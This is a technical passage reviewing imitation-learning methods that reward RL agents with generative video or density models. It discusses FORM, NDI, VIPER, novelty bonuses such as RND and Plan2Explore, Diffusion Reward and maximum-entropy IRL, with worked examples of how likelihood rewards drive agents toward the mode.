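Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Each observation was a set of 6 to 78 numbers describing the state of the body, not an image. They mainly compared FORM with GAIfO, a version of GAIL that doesn't need the expert's actions. They also tried GAIfO with two kinds of regularization, which stop the classifier from becoming too sensitive. Another baseline, behaviour cloning from observations, guesses the expert's actions and copies them. The table gives average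 scores over all 13 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert | 914 |
| GAIfO with both kinds of regularization | 880 |
| GAIfO with a gradient penalty | 864 |
| FORM | 860 |
| GAIfO | 610 |
| Behaviour cloning from observations | 235 |

FORM did about as well as the two regularized versions of GAIfO, scoring higher than both on the harder Reacher task and lower than both on Cheetah Run. Plain GAIfO scored below 5 on all three humanoid tasks, where FORM scored between 691 and 783. The comparison doesn't include a version of FORM without the agent's model, so it doesn't show how much the entropy term helped. Also, the experts were agents trained to convergence on a fixed reward, and their behavior may have had little variety to preserve.

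FORM had a clearer advantage when Jaegle and colleagues added irrelevant information. They attached 8 or 16 binary digits to each observation and kept them constant throughout an episode. The expert's digits came from a fixed pool of patterns, while the agent's could form any pattern. With 8 digits and a pool of 10, at most 4% of the possible patterns appeared in the expert recordings.

In that setting FORM kept its performance, while GAIfO with the gradient penalty got much worse. With 16 digits, GAIfO deteriorated even with a pool of 100 patterns, but FORM still did well on most tasks. A classifier can reject an observation just because its digits are unfamiliar. FORM scores how probable the next observation is given the current one, and digits that never change are easy for both of its models to predict.

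The digits resemble a new background that stays still, so the test is relevant to video. It is less relevant to moving shadows or changing light. If the expert model's training data contained no such changes, the model may give them a low probability, and the agent's model, whose training data includes many of them, will not cancel the penalty.

Jaegle and colleagues point out that images would require larger and more complex generative models. They found that the expert model's likelihood during training poorly predicted how well the agent would later perform, so they had to train an agent with a model to find out whether it was good enough.

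### A lower bound on the entropy of states

NDI (Neural Density Imitation), by Kim and colleagues, rewards a different entropy. Its density covers the expert's actions as well as states, so the corresponding entropy is that of the agent's occupancy, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This entropy can't be calculated directly because it depends on the unknown environment as well as the policy, so NDI maximizes a lower bound on it.

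The entropy of the next state has two parts. One is the mutual information between successive states, or how much the present state reveals about the next. The other is the uncertainty that remains when the present state is known. In a deterministic world where every action leads to a different state, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the agent's choice of action. This explains the form of the bound:

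occupancy entropy ≥ H(s₀) + (1 + γ) H(π) + γ Σ γ^t I(s_t; s_{t+1})

Here H(s₀) is the entropy of the starting state, H(π) is the discounted entropy of the actions, γ is the discount factor, and I is a lower bound on the mutual information. Action entropy enters twice, because the occupancy includes actions and because actions spread out the states. The theorem needs an assumption about the environment, since redundant actions would raise H(π) without spreading out the states.

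The mutual-information term favours an agent that visits many places but moves predictably from each one. Kim and colleagues argue that the term should help in video games with many levels, where random actions almost never reach the later ones.

NDI estimates mutual information using a critic, a function that scores pairs of states. It compares the critic's scores for real successive states with its scores for mismatched pairs. Any critic gives a valid lower bound, but only the best one gives the exact value. Kim and colleagues used a simple critic that gives high scores to pairs of states that are close together.

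They then varied the weight on the mutual-information bonus. The table adds the other bodies and a stronger bonus to the earlier results for the cheetah and Ant. It shows the task reward, with the divergence between the agent's and the expert's actions in brackets. A divergence of 1 means the agent was as far from the expert as a random policy.

| Body | Expert | Weight 0.0001 | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.1 |
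|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,567 | 3,506 (0.15) | 3,458 (0.11) | 1,057 (0.78) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,142 | 5,697 (0.32) | 4,511 (0.17) | 103 (1.41) |
| Walker | 5,006 | 5,171 (0.25) | 5,061 (0.22) | 2,710 (0.41) |
| Ant | 4,362 | 4,158 (0.51) | 4,293 (0.32) | −1,021 (2.41) |
| Humanoid | 5,417 | 5,752 (0.41) | 5,305 (0.12) | 142 (0.89) |

The middle weight gave the lowest divergence on all five bodies. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but their direction is consistent. The weakest bonus gave the highest reward on four of the five bodies, so on those four the agents with the highest reward did not imitate the expert most closely.

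Kim and colleagues averaged the divergence between action distributions over the states that the agent visited. By the chain rule in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, this average equals the reverse KL between whole trajectories, up to a constant factor. The ablation is therefore unusually direct evidence that an entropy bonus brings an agent closer to the expert's distribution. However, each expert was a single trained policy whose actions varied along a bell curve. The experiment shows that the bonus helped to preserve this small variation, but it doesn't show that the bonus would preserve ten ways of fetching a cup.

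The strongest bonus ruined the behaviour, as high temperatures do in the cup table. Kim and colleagues attribute this to too much entropy. But in theory the weight on this term should be close to 1, and the agents failed at 0.1, so the entropy estimate must have been badly off. The critic is one possible cause. It gives high scores to successive states that are close together, so an agent may have been able to earn the bonus by hardly moving. The error in the estimate also means that the weights in the table can't be read as temperatures.

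### The peaks that broke Ant

Kim and colleagues tried NDI with two kinds of density model. One, MADE, is autoregressive, like VIPER's video predictor. The other is an energy-based model, which learns the density only up to a constant factor. The unknown factor doesn't change the best policy, because it adds the same amount to every log-density reward.

On Ant, the energy-based version scored 4,293, behaviour cloning 1,425 and the MADE version 555. Kim and colleagues found spurious peaks in the MADE density and saw reinforcement learning converge to them. The peaks do seem spurious, since the MADE agent earned about an eighth of the expert's reward. But MADE reached the expert's level on the other four bodies, and on Humanoid it beat the energy-based version by 6,088 to 5,305.

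In theory, a full entropy bonus limits the damage from a spurious peak, because at τ = 1 the agent goes there only as often as the model predicts the expert would. NDI's approximate bonus did not protect the agent. This is consistent with the absurd video calculation, in which a temperature only slightly below 1 let the peak dominate. Another possible explanation is that the peaks in Ant were large.

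FORM and NDI are older than VIPER, and neither paper tested its method on images. Kim and colleagues leave visual imitation to future work.

### Frozen diffusion models as rewards

More recent work often replaces the likelihood with a diffusion model's denoising error. *ReWorld* (2026) explains why for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Calculating a video's exact log-likelihood requires an integral over the whole generation process, and the compute needed grows with the square of the number of pixel values. *ReWorld* therefore adds noise to a video, measures how well the model removes it, and treats a low error as a sign of high likelihood.

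A method from 2025 called SMP (Score-Matching Motion Priors) uses such an error to reward agents. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) gives the formula. A frozen diffusion model trained on reference motions tries to predict the noise added to the agent's motion at three noise levels, and the reward is

r = e^(−κ × average error)

where κ sets the scale and a running average puts the errors at different noise levels on the same footing. The inputs are descriptions of motion, not pixels. According to *ExpertGen* (2026), which uses SMP as a baseline, the agent also receives a reward for its task, and the frozen model keeps its behaviour close to the demonstrations. SMP has no term for the agent's own density.

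A simple case shows what the motion reward favours by itself. Suppose one feature of the expert's motion, such as a joint angle, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noisy version is half signal and half noise, the average squared error of a perfect denoiser at the value x is

0.25 + 0.25x²

The expert's own motions have an average error of 0.5, while a joint held at 0 has an error of 0.25. An agent therefore gets the highest reward by holding the average pose, which is the mode of this distribution. SMP needs the task reward to make the agent move.

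Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, show how to correct this with SMILING, a method that trains a second diffusion model on states from all the earlier versions of the agent and subtracts its error from the expert model's error. They prove that the expert model's error alone equals a divergence between the agent and the expert plus the error that even a perfect model of the agent would make. This second term is small when the agent's behaviour is concentrated, much like the entropy in the central identity.

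In the joint example, a model of the motionless agent would make no error, because the angle is always 0. The agent's cost is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. For a perfect imitator, both models have an error of 0.5, so the cost is 0. Subtracting the second error therefore reverses the ranking.

SMILING needs no expert actions. It did better than adversarial methods and behaviour cloning at making simulated humanoids walk, sit, crawl and find their way between poles. These experiments again used states instead of images.

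Many newer rewards leave out the agent's density. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes its aim as distribution matching, but its reward depends only on how close the agent's encoded states are to the nearest expert ones. It notes that maximizing this reward minimizes the cross-entropy, as a likelihood reward does. Diffusion Reward, as *Dream2Reward* describes it, uses the negative entropy of a video model's predictions. This is close to the opposite of an entropy bonus, since it favours situations where the model's predictions have little uncertainty.

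One advantage of a frozen reward is stability. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) proposes energy-based rewards because training a classifier against the agent tends to be unstable. A reward that tracks the agent's density must also change during training, but FORM and SMILING fit their second models by ordinary prediction rather than adversarially.

Some methods compare the agent's behavior with a generated video instead of scoring the behavior's probability. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates a video of the task, encodes 16 of its frames and 16 of the agent's, and rewards similarity between the two sets. *TeViR* (2025) compares the agent's observations with a video predicted from a text description. With a single goal video, the agent has no reason to vary its behavior. But if a model of the expert generated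 a new goal video for every attempt, and the agent could see and follow it, the agent would reproduce the expert's variety without an entropy bonus.

### Estimating the agent's density from images

Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, come closer to the missing test. Their method, CDRED, estimates both the expert's and the agent's densities and has been run on images. It first compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. A set of random networks, which never change, turns this list and the action into further numbers. One predictor learns to reproduce their output on the expert's data and another on the agent's. Each predictor makes small errors where its data are plentiful, so its error b serves as a rough measure of rarity. With the published settings, the reward is proportional to

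−0.8 b_expert + 0.2 b_agent

The agent earns more for doing what is common in the expert's data and rare in its own. These weights correspond roughly to τ = 0.25, the temperature at which the agent in the cup example stands still 80% of the time. The correspondence would be exact if b were a negative log-density, but b combines a squared prediction error with an estimate based on how often each state-action pair has occurred. The policy also receives a separate bonus for action entropy.

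Li, Huang and Su added the second term mainly for exploration, because an untrained agent may be so far from the expert that the first term gives it almost no guidance. They report that the second term made learning faster on simple tasks and improved results on complex ones. They gave it a low weight so that the expert's density would dominate later in training.

The image experiments covered three control-suite tasks with 100 expert trajectories each. CDRED scored higher on Cheetah Run and Reacher Hard than IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that also learns a model of the environment, and the two scored about the same on Walker Run. All the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and CDRED used the agent's actions as well as the images. The results are task rewards, which don't measure whether the agents kept the expert's variety.

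A more direct test would apply FORM's reward to VIPER's frames. VIPER's video predictor gives exact log-probabilities for discrete codes, so a second copy trained on the agent's frames could supply ln q. The second copy would have to keep learning as the agent changed. Both models would also need to be very accurate, because the reward is a small difference between two large numbers. In the earlier crumpled-cloth example, a single frame has a log-probability of −88.7, so a 2% error in one model's estimate would change that frame's reward by 1.8 nats. That is more than twice the 0.73 nats by which standing still beats perfect imitation in the cup example.

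## Novelty bonuses used in place of entropy

Escontrela and colleagues knew that a likelihood reward needs an entropy term. In the paper that introduced VIPER, they derive the KL divergence between the agent's videos and the model's, and they call the entropy in it an "exploration term". But the reward their agents received was

r_t = ln p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) + β r_t^expl

where r_t^expl is a novelty bonus and β is its weight. A novelty bonus pays the agent for reaching states that are new to it or that its models predict badly. Like an entropy bonus, it favours behaviour the agent has rarely shown, so the swap looks natural. However, novelty depends on everything the agent has experienced so far, while the entropy depends only on its current policy, and this can change which behaviour is optimal.

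### How the two bonuses are computed

VIPER's agents that learned with DrQ, an algorithm that builds no model of the environment, used Random Network Distillation (RND) as their novelty bonus, and those that learned with DreamerV3 used Plan2Explore.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network whose random weights never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

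r^expl = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples rose.

Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, uses disagreement. Several small networks each predict a compressed description of the next image from the current state and the chosen action. They start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ where data are scarce and converge where data are plentiful. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

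r^expl = Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μ_k is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks, which was ten in VIPER. Because the bonus doesn't require the real next image, the agent can calculate it for imagined futures and plan a route to places it has never been. With RND, as VIPER uses it, the agent receives the bonus only after reaching such a place.

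### Is novelty an estimate of entropy?

The entropy term is in nats, like the log-likelihood, so a weight of 1 turns the objective into a KL divergence. RND's bonus is a squared distance between the outputs of two networks. Its size varies so much between environments and over time that Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the novelty returns. Plan2Explore's bonus is a variance of image features. Because neither bonus is in nats, setting β = 1 with either one does not set the temperature τ to 1.

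The bonuses also measure novelty over less than a whole video. RND scores each observation separately, so a new sequence of familiar images gets almost no bonus. Plan2Explore can do a little better because the state of its world model summarizes earlier frames.

Sekar and colleagues give their bonus an interpretation in terms of entropy, and this shows most clearly what is missing. Disagreement approximates the information gain, or how much the next image would teach the agent about the workings of its environment:

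information gain = H(next image | state, action) − H(next image | state, action, true dynamics)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked.

As the previous section explained, video entropy is action entropy plus the environment's randomness, minus any ambiguity about the actions. Information gain is conditioned on the action, so it excludes action entropy, and the environment's randomness is subtracted from it. Once the agent understands its environment, the bonus therefore includes neither action entropy nor the environment's randomness.

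In the two-door example, the networks eventually learn that door B leads to one of six rooms. Because they train on squared error, they all predict the average of the six rooms, and their disagreement falls to zero. The agent still incurs a likelihood penalty of ln 6 for not knowing which room comes next. Without another bonus to offset this penalty, it ends up taking door A every time, so Plan2Explore gives no lasting protection against VIPER's preference for predictable states.

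### A bonus that fades

Burda and colleagues write that their random network distillation (RND) bonus disappears over time, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's serious drawbacks. It is a drawback for a bonus used in place of entropy, because an entropy term has to keep working for as long as the agent trains. It would not be one if the agent only needed help finding good behaviour.

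A simple stand-in for RND is a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has produced a given video. Earlier methods have used bonuses of this form. Suppose the agent in the cup example imitates the expert perfectly, standing still 20% of the time and using each way of fetching 8% of the time. To make this mixture optimal, the bonus for each way of fetching must exceed the bonus for standing still by ln(0.20/0.08) = 0.92 nats.

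| Attempts so far | Bonus for standing still | Bonus for each way of fetching | Difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.354 | 0.130 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.92 |

A larger weight delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the bonus is 10/√n and the agent always picks the video with the highest total reward. It tries everything at first. In the long run, it returns to a way of fetching only while that way's bonus exceeds 0.92, which lasts about 119 tries. So the agent fetches the cup about 1,200 times in all and then stands still forever. After a million attempts, fetching makes up 0.12% of its history.

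A fading bonus can still matter a great deal because it affects which behaviour the agent finds. An agent that has only knocked against the table may need the bonus to discover anything better. But better exploration isn't always better for the task. An agent that explores poorly might learn to fetch the cup and keep doing so because it never discovers that standing still scores higher. A good novelty bonus makes the agent more likely to find the mode, which in this case is standing still.

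It is less certain how quickly RND's bonus fades in practice, partly because of the normalization. If the running estimate follows recent returns closely, it shrinks along with the errors, and the bonus keeps roughly the same scale. The bonus would then depend on the relative familiarity of behaviours and might keep the agent switching between them, but the expert's proportions would not determine how often the agent used each one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a variant that draws the target network's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges.

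### A bonus that does not fade

Some prediction errors never go away, however much an agent trains. The usual example is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image can watch it indefinitely.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. They trained one agent with RND and another with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation from the current one and the action. Because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, the second agent could never predict whether one more step near the boundary between two rooms would take it across, and it ended up moving back and forth between them. It scored 400 on average, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

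RND avoids this problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. But after its agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remained rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to reach. An imitator that behaved this way would seek out states that an expert avoids, unless the likelihood reward was strong enough to prevent it.

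If a bonus depends only on the video and never fades, it is part of a fixed reward, so the earlier proof applies and some single video is optimal. Suppose the expert model assigns a probability of one in a million, or a log-likelihood of −13.8, to a video of the robot waving at a flickering screen. A permanent bonus of 0.02 per step for the flicker adds 20 over 1,000 steps, bringing the total to 6.2. Standing still scores −1.61, so the agent always waves at the screen.

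Attraction to noise is not always a mistake, however. Suppose the bonus is the surprise of a perfect model of the environment, −ln P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a_t), measured in nats. Behind door B it averages ln 6, which equals the penalty that the likelihood reward imposes for the six rooms. If the agent also receives an action-entropy bonus at τ = 1, it takes door A 30% of the time, as the expert does. The surprise bonus suffers from the television problem, yet it is closer to the missing entropy than RND or Plan2Explore, which are both designed to ignore randomness. It has to be in the right units, and the likelihood reward has to penalize the same randomness. The Atari agents had no likelihood reward, so there was no such penalty for the bonus to offset.

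### Averaging over past policies

In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019), Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues make the best case for novelty bonuses. They agree that a bonus for prediction error has no effect once the errors reach zero, and that maximizing the log-density of a target distribution leads to its mode. But they argue that an agent's whole history can match a distribution even if none of its individual policies does.

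Their method gives the agent the reward

r(s) = ln p*(s) − ln q̄(s)

where p* is a target distribution over states and q̄ is a density model fitted to the states visited by all the agent's policies so far. The agent trains a new policy on this reward, adds its states to the history, refits the density model and repeats. In game theory this is called fictitious play, where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. The final product is a mixture. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of its past policies at random and follows it to the end.

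In the cup example, suppose each video is a state and the agent always chooses the video with the highest ln p − ln q̄, starting with those it has never tried. After 25 attempts, it has stood still 5 times and used each way of fetching twice, which matches the expert's proportions exactly. Each attempt followed a policy that always does the same thing. Picking at random from the 25 policies therefore reproduces the expert's distribution, but keeping only the last one gives a single behaviour.

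Lee and colleagues show that RND and similar methods have nearly the same structure, and they suggest improving these methods by mixing policies from different stages of training. This works best when every state is equally desirable. An agent that always goes to the state it has visited least will visit all states equally often, whether its bonus is −ln q̄, 1/√n or any other decreasing function of its visits. With a likelihood reward, the choice of function matters, because the bonus has to offset unequal log-likelihoods. In the earlier example with 10/√n, the agent had stood still in 99.88% of its attempts after a million of them, so picking at random from its past policies would hardly ever fetch the cup.

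Turning novelty seeking into distribution matching requires several changes to VIPER. The bonus must be the negative log-density of the agent's history, in nats, and the density model must be able to represent every policy the agent might learn. Each new policy must come close to the best response. The agent must also keep and use its old policies. VIPER's stored training experience may be varied, but the agent it produces is the latest policy. To match videos, the densities must cover whole videos, whereas Lee and colleagues match states.

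Lee and colleagues tested averaging in a small grid with one unusually random square, their version of the noisy television. The averaged agent spread its visits evenly over the grid, while agents using several methods based on prediction errors or counts visited the random square more than the others. Without averaging, the agent swung between the left and right halves of the grid as the density model adjusted to its movements.

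They also trained a simulated arm to explore a table with a block on it, then measured how quickly it could find hidden goals. Their method had a success rate 20% higher than the next best, a curiosity method that rewards prediction error, and reached that method's level in a quarter of the episodes. Without averaging, their method did about as well as the curiosity method. These results support averaging as a way to explore, but the researchers specified the targets themselves, mostly uniform ones, so the experiments don't test imitation of varied recordings.

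### What VIPER's ablation can show

In an ablation using Plan2Explore's novelty bonus, Escontrela and colleagues varied the bonus's weight, β. VIPER's agents collapsed without the bonus. Performance improved as β increased, and was best when the bonus and the likelihood reward had equal weight. In their conclusion, they describe the bonus as an "entropy maximization objective" that makes the agent learn diverse behaviours matching the video model's distribution.

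The ablation measured task return, which cannot support that description. Return would rise whether the bonus helped agents escape poor behaviour early in training or kept their behaviour from collapsing onto the mode later.

The two explanations are especially hard to separate with these recordings because the experts on the control suite probably varied little in how they moved. If all the episodes show nearly the same way of running, an agent that always repeats the most probable motion gets about the same return as an agent that matches the distribution.

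The collapse at β = 0 is, if anything, easier to explain by poor exploration. Because the recordings are so uniform, the true mode should usually look like competent running, and an agent that had found it would probably have scored well. The collapse suggests that the agents got stuck before finding it or reached a spurious peak. Alternatively, small deviations may add up over a long episode, giving even a narrow set of recordings a strange mode.

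A better experiment would use recordings with two distinct behaviours in known proportions, such as passing an obstacle on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. Researchers could then count how often the trained agent passes on each side. They could also switch off the bonus late in training. The agent should behave much the same afterwards if the bonus had only helped it explore, but should drift towards always passing on the left if the bonus was keeping it away from the mode.

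### Diffusion Reward

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, kept the novelty bonus but changed the other half of the reward. Their method rewards the agent for being in situations where a video model trained on the expert is certain about what comes next:

r^ce = Σ_x p_θ(x | past frames) ln p_θ(x | past frames)

This is the negative of the model's entropy, given the past frames. The agent's actual next frame does not appear in the formula and affects the reward only later, once it is one of the past frames.

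Like VIPER, the method compresses each frame into a grid of codes. A diffusion model then generates a possible next frame by starting from random codes and removing the noise in ten steps, guided by the two preceding frames. The exact log-probability of this frame is too hard to compute, so Huang and colleagues use a bound on it as the reward. In their main experiments, they generate one frame for each step the agent takes.

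The method assumes that the model's predictions vary little after expert behaviour and more after anything else. To check this, Huang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the expert's actions with random ones and measured how different the generated frames looked from one another. The average difference was 0.017 for expert videos, 0.037 with 25% random actions and 0.065 with 75%, then fell slightly to 0.060 when all the actions were random.

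With a perfect model, this reward is the average likelihood reward that a perfect imitator would earn on its next step. It is therefore the same for all of the agent's immediate options, and it is higher where the expert has few options.

In the two-door example, the agent earns 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.61 for the choice between doors, whichever it opens. At the next step it earns 0 behind door A, where the room is certain, and −ln 6 = −1.79 behind door B. It therefore always takes door A, by a margin of 1.79 nats, compared with 0.94 under a likelihood reward. It would still take door A if the expert took door B 99% of the time, whereas an agent with a likelihood reward switches to door B at about 86%.

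The reward also depends on how certain the model is in situations the expert never reached, and training does little to determine that certainty. Random actions made the predictions more varied, but reinforcement learning searches for behavior that is an exception to this pattern. Holding still might be one exception, since a model can often predict the next frame confidently by repeating the last.

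Ignoring the actual next frame helps a reward generalize to new expert videos. Huang and colleagues found that VIPER's log-likelihood reward was much lower on new expert videos than on the videos the model had trained on, while rewards based on the model's certainty dropped far less. A small unfamiliar detail can make a frame improbable without making the model's prediction of what the expert would do next uncertain.

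### Novelty in Diffusion Reward

The full reward in Diffusion Reward has three parts:

r = (1 − α) r̄^ce + α r^RND + r^task

The reward has three parts. The first is the certainty reward, standardized with the mean and standard deviation of the expert videos. The second is the RND bonus, and the third is the task's own reward for success.

Huang and colleagues varied the novelty weight α on two tasks for a simulated robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. Performance was best at about α = 0.95. It was much worse near α = 1, where the certainty reward disappears, and at low values, where the novelty bonus disappears. At α = 0.95, the formula gives novelty 19 times the weight of certainty, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative influence because the two rewards have different units. For a third task, turning a pen in the hand, they set α to 0 because the novelty bonus could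 lead the robot to drop the pen. This change suggests that the bonus is a tool for exploration rather than an estimate of the missing entropy, which would not need a different weight for each task.

In another ablation, Huang and colleagues removed the random noise from the process that generates the next frame, so that the same past frames always gave the same reward. Performance fell, as it also did with too much noise. They compare the effect of the noise to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, but random variation in a reward averages out of the expected return and so cannot make varied behaviour optimal. It can still disrupt learning enough to help an agent leave a poor policy. Removing the noise may also have changed the average reward, since the model then generates a different frame.

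Huang and colleagues tested the method on 7 tasks from MetaWorld and 3 tasks with the robot hand, and reported success rates 38% and 35% higher, respectively, than those of the best competing methods. The method also helped agents learn several tasks that were missing from the expert videos.

However, all the methods in this comparison received the task reward, so the results show how well each learned reward speeds up the search for a goal that the task reward already specifies, not which behaviour the learned reward would favour on its own. When Huang and colleagues removed the task reward from their method, performance dropped dramatically, though it held up better on the door task. They suggest that the novelty bonus partly replaced the missing reward there because opening the door was a novel event.

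VIPER did worse than RND alone in these experiments, even though it also had a novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues think the log-likelihoods varied so widely in scale that the bonus had little effect. Standardizing them in the same way as the certainty reward improved VIPER, especially at turning the pen and at pushing a mug under a coffee machine, but it still did worse than Diffusion Reward. If the log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 20 nats, standardizing them has the same effect as multiplying the bonus's weight by 20. If the bonus were an entropy measured in nats, this would raise the temperature from 1 to 20, and the agent would behave almost at random. A novelty bonus has no correct weight, so rescaling it is ordinary tuning.

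An ablation compared the two rewards more fairly by pairing each of them with each kind of video model. The certainty reward worked better than log-likelihood, and the diffusion model worked better than VIPER's transformer. The ablation covered only the door and hammer tasks, with three runs each, and it measured success, as the main experiments did. Huang and colleagues use "generative diversity" to mean the variety of the video model's predictions, and they did not measure the variety of the agent's behaviour.

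### XIPER

XIPER, by Yang and colleagues, continues this practice by adding Plan2Explore's bonus, with β = 1, to the likelihood reward for the translated frames. Its project page, *RL from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Models* (2026), lists it as a paper at ECML, a machine-learning conference. Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging exploration and do not derive an entropy term. Their description is more accurate than calling the bonus entropy, but without an entropy term, nothing offsets the likelihood reward's bias toward the mode.

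They varied β on three control tasks. Removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks but made it much worse on others, such as Cheetah Run, and β = 1 gave the most consistent results. This fits the view that the bonus helps mainly where good behaviour is hard to find. The gains from removing it also suggest that, on some tasks, the bonus was still distracting the agents at the end of training, after as many as 10 million steps. But a loss of variety could also raise task return, as it may have for the cheetah trained by Kim and colleagues, so these results do not settle the matter either.

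XIPER computes the likelihood of the translated video, so a KL divergence would also need the entropy of the translated videos. If the translator turns two different movements into the same expert frames, the agent's videos can be varied before translation and repetitive after it. Plan2Explore works on the agent's original frames, so it cannot detect the repetition.

Yang and colleagues criticize adversarial imitation for its tendency towards mode collapse, but they evaluate XIPER only by task return. Their recordings are 50 episodes per task from trained agents, so, as with VIPER's recordings, an agent could lose nearly all of the expert's variety without a noticeable change in its score.

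## When the most probable behaviour serves the expert's goal

Mode seeking can help an agent complete the expert's task, even though it stops the agent from reproducing the full range of the expert's behaviour. For example, if an expert sometimes fumbles when picking up a cup, an agent that matches the expert's distribution will fumble too. If each mistake is less probable than a good attempt, an agent that settles on the most probable video will avoid the mistakes and can outperform the expert.

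### An expert who is usually right

The standard form of this argument comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the expert's paths. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add preferences that the demonstrations don't support. If actions fully determine what happens, this gives

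p(x) = e^(R(x)) / Z

where R(x) is the reward of path x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(x) = R(x) − ln Z

Since Z is the same for every path, an agent rewarded with ln p(x) receives the expert's own reward minus a constant, so the most probable video is also the one that has the highest expert reward.

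Suppose a robot's operator values a full cup at 3, a half-spilled cup at 1 and a dropped cup at 0, and exactly one video shows each outcome. The formula gives these videos probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. A perfect imitator spills and drops the cup as often as the operator does, so it averages a value of 2.65, while an agent that always produces the most probable video fills the cup every time and gets 3.

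If heads on the weighted coin is a correct step and tails is a slip, a typical sequence of 1,000 flips contains about 400 slips. The most probable sequence, all heads, contains none, though it is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route calculated from road speeds. The result shows that a learned reward can predict the choices of real experts, but not that the most probable route was better than the driver's.

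### Where the argument breaks

The argument requires a noisily rational expert, a deterministic world, one video per outcome and an accurate model. A noisily rational expert makes mistakes, but produces better videos more often than worse ones.

The cup example violates noisy rationality. The formula implies that standing still is worth ln(0.20/0.08) = 0.92 more to the expert than fetching the cup, but in the example the expert prefers fetching the cup.

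For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiply e^(R(x)) by the environment's transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. The log-likelihood then includes the log-probabilities of the transitions as well as the reward. In the two-door example, the expert takes door B 70% of the time, which implies that door B is worth ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 more than door A. An agent that maximizes likelihood still takes door A, because it would take door B only if B were worth at least ln 6 = 1.79 more.

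A similar problem arises when several videos show the same outcome, but here the expert's own choices divide the probability. Suppose an expert assigns bringing tea a value 1 higher than bringing water, and so brings tea 73% of the time. If there are five equally likely routes for the tea and one for the water, each tea video has a probability of 15% and the water video has 27%, so the most probable video shows the less valuable drink. The cup example also fits this description. An expert who chooses between fetching and idling before choosing a route fetches 80% of the time and looks quite rational.

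Ziebart and colleagues found the same problem in earlier models that assume a driver makes a noisy choice at each junction rather than among whole paths. In their example, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. In such models, the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

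Even if the expert is rational, an inaccurate model can lead the agent to behaviour that the model wrongly assigns a high probability. This may have happened with the stationary arms in RLBench.

### Chess models that beat the players they imitate

There is good evidence that a model can outperform its demonstrators by concentrating on probable behaviour. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of human chess games, taken from a database of about a billion games on the website Lichess. One model, ChessFormer 1000, was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The models were not given the board or the rules.

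A model can generate moves at a temperature of 1, which reproduces the frequencies it has learned, or at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable moves. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

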